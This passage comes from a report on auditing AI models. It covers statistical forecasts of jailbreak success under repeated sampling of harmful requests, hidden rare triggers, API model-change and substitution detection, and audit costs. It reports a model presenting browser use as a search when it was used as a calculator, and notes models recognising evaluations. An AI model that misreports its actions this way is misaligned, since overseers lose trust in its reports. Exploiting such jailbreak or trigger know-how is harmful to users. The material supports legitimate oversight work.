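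| Attempts per prompt | Forecast from the average | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

The two columns are nearly identical at ten attempts, so a small test would not reveal the mistake. A forecast has to model how the rates differ between prompts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the prompts' rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Given a prompt's rate, the number of harmful answers in n attempts is binomial. The program finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. For large N, the share of prompts that have produced no harmful answer after N attempts is then approximately proportional to N^(−α), which gives

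clean share after N attempts = (clean share after n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

If 40% of the prompts have produced no harmful answers after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 40% × 0.1^0.3, or about 20%. The other 80% would have produced at least one.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of prompting method, model and automatic judge. Using 100 attempts per request, their forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by about 6 points at most. The forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, though usually only slightly. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose to 2.9 points. The comparison method, which assumes that each request's observed rate is its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it treats a request that produced no harmful answers in 100 attempts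 as if it never could.

These prediction errors do not include the automatic judge's mistakes, because the same judge marked both the small sample and the full 1,000 attempts. Those mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, so an auditor needs to check the flagged answers before extrapolating.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) applied a Beta model to mathematics problems, coding problems and harmful requests in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They had 10,000 recorded attempts for each of 100 to 200 problems per dataset, and forecast success rates for up to 1,000 attempts from much smaller samples. Their forecasts were closer to the recorded results than those of earlier methods. The most common earlier method fits a line to the logarithm of the average success rate and sometimes predicted rates above 100%. The average success rate over the first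 attempts depends heavily on the easier problems, which soon stop contributing new successes.

Kazdan and colleagues also change how the auditor divides attempts among problems. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. The rule favors hard problems because they determine what happens after many attempts, while it hardly matters whether an easy one succeeds 25% or 75% of the time. In simulations with one very hard problem among many easier ones, this rule gave much better forecasts than giving every problem the same number of attempts. On the real datasets, Kazdan and colleagues could not clearly separate its benefit from that of the Beta model.

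Neither Beta model allows for a prompt whose rate is exactly zero. Both forecasts approach 100% as the number of attempts grows, so both would eventually be wrong about the two prompts in the table. An auditor cannot tell from 100 clean attempts whether a prompt's rate is zero or 1 in 10,000. Both models also treat attempts as independent, so they don't apply to people who learn from each refusal or agents that revise their work after feedback. They don't cover longer attempts either, which can uncover abilities that any number of short ones would miss.

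### Ranking agents on fewer tasks

Running many tasks is often the most expensive part of auditing an agent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* examines whether results on some of a benchmark's tasks can stand in for results on all of them. It uses existing results from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds.

Its rule is to keep only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails cannot distinguish between two agents. Under a standard model of test questions, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. This product is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% and only 0.05 at 5%. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. It failed on the eighth, a scientific coding test called SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks fell in the range.

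On the seven benchmarks, the average rank correlation between the reduced and full tests was 0.94, and the lowest was 0.87. The rankings also stayed similar for later agents and for scaffolds that had not been used to choose the tasks. Some of this agreement arises because the full score includes the tasks in the reduced test.

Absolute scores were much harder to predict than rankings. The paper measures accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. Even with the best task-selection method for each benchmark, R² fell from 0.90 when one agent was held out at a time to 0.65 when a whole scaffold was held out. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² fell below zero, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. If a new scaffold changes every agent's score by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same but the predicted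 scores are wrong.

Later studies suggest that random selection may do nearly as well for ranking. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), 15 random tasks from each benchmark gave an average rank correlation of 0.932 with the full results at an estimated 82% lower cost, and 30 tasks gave 0.976. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which random sampling was hard to beat, particularly for systems not in the earlier data. A single random draw can still rank systems poorly. The worst draw in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* had a correlation of 0.54 on a benchmark where the mid-range rule averaged 0.92.

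*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) selected 40 tasks that require 17% of the runs in its full test. For 24 sets of results, choosing the tasks carefully hardly improved the ranking over other balanced selections of the same size, but it made the scores more accurate. These scores still differed from the full-test scores by 2.3 points on average and by up to 9.8.

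A high rank correlation is most useful to someone choosing among many agents. In the test with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selections ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but most of the mistakes probably involve agents with similar scores, which are often the ones a buyer is comparing. An auditor more often has to decide whether one model exceeds a fixed limit, such as completing a fifth of a set of dangerous tasks, which can't be determined from a ranking.

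The mid-range rule also discards the tasks that nearly all earlier agents failed. Those tasks add mostly noise to a ranking, but a new and dangerous ability would first appear in them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* advises against using the rule for claims about absolute capability and recommends a full run after a large jump in performance. The rule also requires full test results from at least five to ten agents, so it does not help an auditor with one model and a private test.

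### When the future resembles the sample

All these forecasts depend on the untested cases being like the tested ones. Forecasts of the riskiest query require the same mixture of queries and a line that stays straight. Forecasts for repeated attempts require fixed rates that follow the assumed curve, and those from reduced benchmarks require tasks to keep their relative difficulty for new agents. None allows for a separate trigger that the sample does not contain.

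Suppose one query in 10,000 contains a trigger. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the flawed model's ten highest scores, fitted line and forecast will be the same as a safe model's. But a deployment of a million queries would contain about 100 triggers. This is the situation in the worst-case proofs, and a perfectly straight line in the sample does not rule it out.

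An auditor can test part of the assumption by holding back data. With 10,000 queries, the auditor can fit the line to 1,000 and forecast the riskiest of the other 9,000. If the forecast is far off, the method does not suit this model and these queries. A good forecast supports extending the line somewhat further, but a trigger that appears once in a million queries would probably be in neither part of the data.

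The assumption is most realistic when a developer replaces one model with a similar one for the same users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and replaced the last reply in each with one written by the new model. They used the share of these replies that were bad to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results.

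In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that their typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system. Changes in what users asked would alone have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

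A simulation that replayed real conversations predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave about as well, overall, as assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. But the simulation was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying real conversations also removes most signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of some conventional tests.

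Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but OpenAI says that even its own version cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

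The assumption is less likely to hold when a product gains new tools or attracts different users, and even less likely when people change their requests in response to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues exclude such people from their forecasts. They also suggest measuring elicitation probabilities after release, so that the developer can update the forecast as real queries arrive. An outside auditor could do this only with continuing access to those queries.

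## Observation of live APIs that change or swap models

The estimates in the earlier sections assume that one model answers all the auditor's queries. A provider can break that assumption without changing the model's name. It may retrain the model to block a new attack, compress the weights to save money, edit the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) or send some requests to a cheaper model. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

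Suppose an auditor spreads 1,000 queries evenly over ten weeks, and the model's failure rate rises from 2% to 8% halfway through. The pooled estimate is about 5%, with a 95% interval from 3.6% to 6.4%. That interval excludes both the old rate and the new one, and more queries would only narrow it around 5%. If the auditor tests one subject at a time and the model changes between the chemistry questions and the hacking questions, the auditor may also mistake the change for a difference between the subjects.

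### Monitoring with a single token

Chauvin and colleagues' check with the letter "x", called log-probability tracking, also asks for the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages from two batches of responses. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two batches, and k is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

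S = (1/k) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

To see whether S is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle the responses between the batches many times and recalculate it.

Chauvin and colleagues first tried this test on 290 altered copies of five small open models. It gave a changed copy a higher score than an unchanged one 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a method that repeats 100 algebra questions and 67% for one that compares longer answers. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

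Live monitoring needs a much stricter rule than a laboratory test, because hourly checks with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year. Chauvin and colleagues compared adjacent windows of 24 hourly responses from each endpoint. They declared a change only if S exceeded 1.0, meaning that a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7, and was also at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. The second condition was meant to keep endpoints with naturally noisy outputs from repeatedly setting off the alarm.

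The 189 endpoints returned more than 1.7 million responses in over four months. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. All but three of these changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. The overall rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at a steady rate, a three-month audit has about a 19% chance of encountering at least one change if it covers one endpoint, and about a 66% chance if it covers five.

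The rate varied a lot between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints. But OpenAI's endpoints were tracked for only 6.9 years in total, so by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

Nobody knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real changes to a model. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. In at least one case the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. The strict rule may also have missed small changes.

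At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly tracking costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year. The method that compares longer answers would cost $146, and the algebra questions would cost $332. The main obstacle is that most endpoints do not return log-probabilities. Providers can also block such cheap requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter.

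### Inputs on which two tokens nearly tie

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for log-probabilities with a method that uses only the output text. The method relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

Let d be the difference between the model's raw scores for those two tokens. At temperature T, the model picks the first one with probability

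p = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)).

If the tokens are tied, d is 0 and p is 50% at any temperature. If a change to the model then raises d to 0.01, p rises only to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, and detecting the change would take hundreds of thousands of queries. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises to 99.995%, and a few queries are enough to detect it.

The evidence that each query gives about a small change is proportional to

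p(1 − p) × (δ/T)²,

where δ is the amount by which the change moves d. For tied tokens, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, so the evidence grows without limit as the temperature falls. For tokens that are not tied, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows. The model gives the same answer before and after the change, and the auditor learns nothing.

Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and variation in the serving system make many prompts behave like ties. To find them, the auditor sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints, using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint.

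Before that search, Chauvin and colleagues had set up a separate test to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days. They collected 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, then three new answers to each every day. They measured the distance between the reference and new answers as half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies, so a prompt that goes from an even split between two tokens to only one of them scores 0.5. Because three answers give a noisy estimate, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

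Eight endpoints changed in this way. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Two other changes may reflect the replacement of one DeepSeek model by its successor. Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. But the data cover only three weeks and a different set of endpoints, so they can't show that changes have become more common.

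Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year, based on their daily checks of low-priced endpoints. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year, roughly 15 times as much as log-probability tracking, because each check takes 15 queries instead of one.

### Does the endpoint serve the model it names?

Monitoring compares an endpoint with its own past, so it can't detect that a provider has served the wrong model from the first day. A substitution test can detect this because it compares the endpoint with a trusted copy of the advertised model.

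Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several such tests and found weaknesses in all of them. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit compressed version were right about half the time, no better than chance. Benchmark scores also differed little, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on a knowledge test and its compressed version 77.8%. Comparing answers word for word at temperature zero was too sensitive, because across 100 prompts the outputs of commercial APIs never exactly matched those of a local copy.

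Cai and colleagues also examined an equality test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, which compares the distributions of two sets of answers. According to *AgentProv* (2026), this approach flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints. But Cai and colleagues found that when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed model, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest endpoint.

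Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more information from each paid query by using a local copy of the model. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the API once each and generates 100 answers to each prompt locally. The auditor then scores every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its tokens appear. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of local answers. If the API's answers land too often at one end or in the middle, the API differs from the local copy in some way.

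Zhu and colleagues measured the share of audits that detect a substitution, averaged over all mixtures from no substitution to complete substitution. For 4-bit compressed versions of three models, this average was 39% to 64%. For 8-bit versions it was 5% to 13%, close to the 5% false-alarm rate. An auditor with 100 queries will therefore usually miss mild compression.

### Why honest providers fail the tests

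Two providers can run identical weights and still return different text. They may choose different temperatures, exclude unlikely tokens at different cutoffs, penalise repetition or add their own system prompt, usually without telling customers. Zhu and colleagues found that one provider's API dropped the space at the start of each answer, so the equality test flagged the API every time. With the space restored, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

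With enough queries, a test of whether two distributions are exactly equal will flag any difference, however harmless. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers of the same open-weight model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to compression and differences in low-level software. If an auditor treated every such difference as fraud, nearly all of these comparisons would lead to an accusation.

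Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, instead ask whether any legitimate way of serving the model could explain the answers. The test uses a local copy of the claimed model:

1. Score each answer by how surprising its tokens are to the local model, compared with what that model would expect of its own writing. Divide by the standard deviation, so that a score above 3 is rare for genuine answers.
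2. Find the temperature at which the scores add up as nearly as possible to zero. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause, because they affect the whole batch.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3. A substitute model leaves individual answers that look odd at any temperature.
4. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. To set it, run the same procedure on the local model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, find the count that each exceeds only 5% of the time, and take the highest.

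For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was seven out of 200. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a substitute, about 20 of the 200 answers come from it, and typically several of these must look odd for the total to reach eight. This table gives the chance of detecting that 10% substitution:

| Substitute | Short answers, 200 queries | Short answers, 400 queries | Long answers, 200 queries | Long answers, 400 queries |
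|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows show the previous release from two providers. The test almost never detected substitution in long answers from the developer's platform, and doubling the queries did not help. Across both models that Mei and colleagues audited, 200 queries were enough to detect 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. They built these mixtures themselves from real and locally generated answers, so the figures do not come from detecting actual substitution by a provider.

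All 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as plain and honest passed, with false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. They based this classification on the providers' own descriptions and a short check of whether each endpoint applied the temperature setting. They excluded ten endpoints that compressed the model to 4 bits, added a system prompt or did not apply the temperature setting. One that openly added a system prompt triggered the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. When the list of legitimate configurations did not include repetition penalties, the test falsely flagged the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time.

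An audit of 200 queries cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. But API-TAIL and the rank-based test both require the model's weights, so outside auditors can't use them on most leading commercial models.

### Detecting a partial swap

A provider that replaces only some answers is harder to catch, and the replacement can be accidental. Chauvin and colleagues' border-input study cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak.

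Zhang and colleagues show that detecting a partial swap can take as many queries as finding a trigger that occurs in a fraction f × q of queries. Here f is the share of requests sent to the substitute, and q is the share of the substitute's answers that the claimed model would practically never give. If f is 10% and q is 50%, 60 queries give a 95% chance of detection.

The number of queries needed rises steeply if the substitute has no such telltale answers. Suppose that, when asked to toss a coin, the claimed model says "heads" 50% of the time and the substitute says it 70% of the time. If the substitute answers 10% of queries, the endpoint says "heads" 52% of the time. Telling 52% from 50% takes about 6,800 queries, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the substitution. Halving the substitute's share of answers quadruples that number of queries.

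Zhang and colleagues ask endpoints for random numbers and strings, because models differ in the outputs they produce for such requests. In a test of how well the method ranked altered endpoints above unaltered ones, it needed roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries at substitution rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Their practical test, which fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, used 80 queries and detected 30% substitution 85% of the time for the four fifths of model pairs that differed enough.

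### Closed models and resellers

An auditor can't run a local copy of a closed model but can compare a reseller's API with the developer's own. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Five prompts, with 50 answers to each, gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for the four models they studied in detail, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 for a one-time reference sample of 5,000 queries.

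The method is also sensitive to settings. Miao and colleagues kept the same model but changed its configuration. For DeepSeek, modest instructions, such as a request for lowercase answers, caused the test to flag at least 99% of audits. They state that the test cannot determine what caused a difference.

Other tests use behaviour that such settings should affect less. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to repeat the same wrong answers. In simulations, it detected 95% of cases in which 15% of the answers came from a substitute model, and in the field it flagged seven of 28 endpoints. Auditing GPT-6 Astra this way costs about $0.67, once the auditor has a reference. *AgentProv* records which tools an agent chooses in a given situation, because small changes to a prompt rarely alter that choice.

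Providers can try to defeat all these methods by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the genuine model. The rank-based test and API-TAIL use ordinary-looking prompts partly to make this harder. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, which can prove which model is running inside a protected part of the processor. In their test, the hardware protection reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load. However, it works only if the provider installs it.

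### Using the checks in a longer audit

An alarm shows that outputs have changed or differ from a reference, but not whether the model has become more dangerous or capable. A jump in the probabilities after the letter "x" could come from new chips or from the removal of safety training. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence about safety. If a provider added a separate filter that blocks requests about weapons, the audit's results would change but the answer to "x" would not.

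The auditor therefore needs the cheap check to show when something may have changed, and some of the audit's own questions to show whether it matters:

1. Choose one provider and the most specific model version on offer, and record every setting. A gateway such as OpenRouter can otherwise send requests to different providers. A contractual promise of a fixed version helps, if the auditor can get one.
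2. Before the audit starts, run a substitution test and collect reference answers for monitoring.
3. Send the audit's questions in random order over the whole period, so that a change affects every subject equally.
4. Monitor the endpoint hourly or daily. Also set aside some of the audit's questions and repeat them at the start, in the middle and at the end.
5. After an alarm, repeat the set-aside questions and analyse the results from before and after the change separately. Leave out queries sent between the last clear check and the alarm, because either version may have answered them.

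The set-aside questions detect only fairly large changes. If answers are as noisy as in Miller's example, asking 200 questions once in each period gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 11 points in the score on those questions. The same chance of detecting a 3-point change would require about 2,900 questions.

Splitting the results also reduces precision. If the model changes halfway through an audit of 1,000 queries, each version gets only 500, and the standard error at a 50% pass rate rises from 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points. An auditor can reserve some of the budget for this, or reduce the risk by working faster where rate limits allow. At 0.86 changes a year, the chance of a change during the audit falls from 19% if it lasts three months to less than 2% if it lasts a week.

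## Spending records: what audits cost in money and time

The model is less likely to change during a quick audit, but providers limit how quickly an auditor can work. They charge by the token, cap the tokens an account can use per minute and often cap its monthly spending. Published bills show roughly what an audit costs, although most cover little beyond the fees for the tested models.

### What published bills leave out

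In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. They made 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run, at September 2025 prices. They also report about 2.5 billion tokens, which would mean an average price of $16 per million. Input tokens cost $15 per million for the most expensive model and $0.10 for the cheapest, so the cost and token totals may not cover the same calls.

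The leaderboard kept growing, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* later put the total cost at about $46,000 for 242 passes, each taking one agent through one benchmark. A pass through 50 software problems typically cost $163, but the most expensive cost $1,600. On GAIA, a 165-task test of general assistants, the typical cost was $140 and the maximum $2,829. Taking one agent through all the benchmarks cost about $800. Most passes were not repeated.

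The $46,000 covers only API fees, not staff or the rent for the hundreds of virtual machines on which the agents worked. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they wrote shared software for the setup. They also paid for runs they could not use, because leaked test data had invalidated one agent's results.

Cybersecurity runs are longer and cost more. AISI capped each run at 50 million tokens and paid about $10 per run on average, and always less than $60. Without the caching discount for text the model has already processed, 50 million input tokens would cost $200 even at the November 2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5, so AISI presumably benefited from cached input or cheaper models. Irregular, which capped runs at 1,000 turns instead, paid under $1 per run for easy challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for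 a few.

Neither organisation itemises these costs. A cost per run probably doesn't include pay for the people who build the simulated networks and check the results. A test also takes many runs. At $10 per run, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $7,100 per model.

Auditors of open-weight models can pay for hardware instead of tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two of their three models on their own deployment and reached the third through a paid API. The two models they ran themselves used about 3,500 GPU hours for 40,000 of the 60,000 attempts, or about five GPU minutes per attempt.

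### Why a reported cost can be wrong

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, a November 2026 study of how to choose an agent on a limited budget, recalculated the leaderboard's costs from its token records. The formula for one model call is

cost = (I − R − W) × p_I + R × p_R + W × p_W + O × p_O.

I is the number of input tokens, of which R came from the cache and W were new to it. O is the number of output tokens, and each p is the matching price. An agent resends its history at every step, so R can be most of the total.

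The typical published cost matched the recalculated one, but some were far off. The worst was $489.29 for a run that should have cost $41.76. That is 11.7 times the correct amount, apparently because the records counted cached tokens twice. For another run, the leaderboard reported $1,789.67 instead of $180.13. Costs for OpenAI's o3 were five times too high at current prices because they used a price list from before a large cut.

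A smaller test can also give a misleading estimate of the full test's cost. Keeping only medium-difficulty tasks preserves the ranking of agents, as described earlier, but in the study, it understated the full test's cost by 20.4% on 48 software problems. The hardest problems cost $4.38 per attempt and the medium ones $2.59, since agents tend to keep working on problems they cannot solve. An auditor can avoid this error by estimating the cost from a separate random sample of tasks, which came within 1% of the full cost on the same problems.

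Even the recalculated figures cover only tokens. They exclude hosting, outside tools and human review.

### Three audits at current prices

The following examples use Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, it cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens on 25 November 2026. Writing a million tokens to the five-minute cache cost $5, and reading a million from it cost $0.20.

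The speed limits depend on an account's usage tier. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, on 1 December 2026 the Start tier allowed 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute for this model. The Scale tier allowed 13,000 requests, 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. Input tokens read from the cache do not count towards these limits.

To explain one answer, the auditor sends 2,000 altered copies of a 500-token prompt and gets 50 tokens back each time. The 1 million input tokens cost $4 and the 100,000 output tokens cost $2. The explanation can still be unstable after 2,000 altered copies, so the auditor might repeat the whole procedure 20 times, which would cost $120.

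**Comparing agents.** Detecting a 2-point difference between two coding agents took about nine runs of a 500-task test per agent. Nine runs are 4,500 attempts, which use about 1.9 billion tokens per agent at roughly 426,000 tokens per attempt.

The price depends on how many of those tokens are repeats. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, two models could hold at most 65,536 tokens at once and the third 256,000, and the agents never shortened their history. An average attempt therefore contained at most about 129,000 different tokens, so at least 70% of the 426,000 must have been history sent again. The agents also made about 31 tool calls per attempt, and if their history grew steadily, the share was over 90%. This example assumes 90% repeated input, 8% new input and 2% output:

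| Tokens | Millions | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | 1,725 | $6,901 | $345 |
| New input | 153 | $613 | $767 |
| Output | 38 | $767 | $767 |
| Total | 1,917 | $8,281 | $1,879 |

The real bill could easily be higher. At the leaderboard's median of $3.26 per software problem, 4,500 attempts would cost $14,670.

An auditor needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If each query uses 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the input costs $60 and the output $300. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, which providers bill as output, the total would rise from $360 to $1,560.

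Dividing each type of usage by its limit gives the shortest possible time for each audit:

| Audit | Cost | Start tier | Scale tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation | $6 | 30 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Nine agent runs, cached | $1,879 | 96 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Nine agent runs, uncached | $8,281 | 15.7 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 30,000 queries | $360 | 38 minutes | 8 minutes |

These times are optimistic, because new accounts may start with lower limits and Anthropic also restricts how quickly an account's usage can grow. An agent also has to finish each step before starting the next, so if an attempt takes ten minutes, completing all 4,500 in 96 minutes requires running about 470 at once.

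The monthly spending cap can delay an audit much more. It is $500 on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build, the next tier up, and $200,000 on Scale. An auditor on the Start tier could afford 83 explanations a month, so neither money nor time is much of an obstacle to getting one. The 30,000 queries also fit under the cap, but a second search would have to wait until the next month. Even with caching, the agent test would have to be spread over four calendar months. It would take more than two months even if the auditor started on the last day of a month, although the rate limits alone would allow it in 96 minutes.

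Anthropic assigns tiers automatically, and an auditor cannot move up by making a deposit or purchase. Auditors can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones, and some may get research credits or a separate agreement.

Searching for rare failures in agents can exceed the highest standard cap. At AISI's average of $10 per run, 30,000 cybersecurity runs would cost $300,000.

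These totals also leave out grading and the agents' workspaces. Having a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read all 30,000 answers with their prompts and write a 50-token verdict on each would add $75. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need 500 hours. Running each of the 4,500 agent attempts in a 4-gigabyte container for 20 minutes would have cost $540 at the prices OpenAI charged in September 2026.

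### What batching and caching save

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. This suits questions that don't depend on each other's answers. Batching cuts the cost of the explanation to $3 and of the 30,000 queries to $180. On the Start tier, Anthropic accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch, so the whole search fits.

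Batching is awkward for agents because each step depends on the result of the last. The auditor could batch all 4,500 attempts one step at a time, but each batch would have to finish before the next could start, and the cached history might expire during the wait.

Caching cuts the cost of the agent test by 77%. It helps much less with the explanation, because a cache can reuse a prompt only up to the first word that differs, and the perturbations change different words. When an auditor asks many questions about one long document, putting the document first and the question last allows the cache to reuse the document. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so if an agent waits longer than that for a slow program, the auditor may have to pay again for the agent's history. Writing to a one-hour cache costs $8 per million tokens, compared with $5 for the standard cache. The batch and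 cache discounts can be combined.

### Stopping early

An auditor can save more by ending a test once the answer is clear. Whether this is safe depends on the question and the stopping rule.

An auditor searching for a rare failure can stop at the first confirmed case, since one case proves that the flaw exists. If the flaw affects one input in 10,000, the search then takes about 9,500 queries on average instead of 30,000, and costs $114 instead of $360. But a long clean record doesn't justify stopping early, because ending the search after 10,000 clean queries would leave the 3/n bound at 3 in 10,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 clean queries would give.

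An auditor who stops at the first failure also cannot calculate the failure rate in the usual way. Dividing one failure by the number of queries gives an estimate about nine times too high on average, because a few audits find a failure early by chance and produce very high estimates.

Checking results repeatedly also raises the risk of a false alarm in tests of averages. Suppose a model's true pass rate is exactly at the permitted limit, and the auditor raises an alarm if the measured rate differs from the limit at the 5% significance level. One check at the end gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the auditor checks five times as results come in and stops at the first significant difference, the false-alarm rate rises to about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%. A simple remedy for five checks is to require significance at the 1% level each time, which keeps the total risk at or below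 5%.

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a more efficient method in the 1940s. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether an agent completes 20% of dangerous tasks, which the rules allow, or 30%, which they do not:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each success, multiply it by 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. After each failure, multiply it by 0.70/0.80, or 0.875.
3. Stop and conclude 30% if the ratio reaches 20. Stop and conclude 20% if it falls to 1/20.

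Each kind of mistake then has a probability of at most 5%, even though the auditor checks after every run. A conventional test with the same error rates needs about 200 independent runs, while this one needs roughly 100 on average. At $10 per run, that saves about $1,000. The test can take longer if the true rate lies between the two values.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* also evaluated a less careful rule, which stopped testing when it predicted that more data would not improve any agent's estimated accuracy by much. On the software problems, this rule cut the share of the budget used by 16 percentage points, but the share of acceptable choices fell from 76% to 61%. A choice was acceptable if the agent was affordable and the data could not distinguish it from the best affordable agent.

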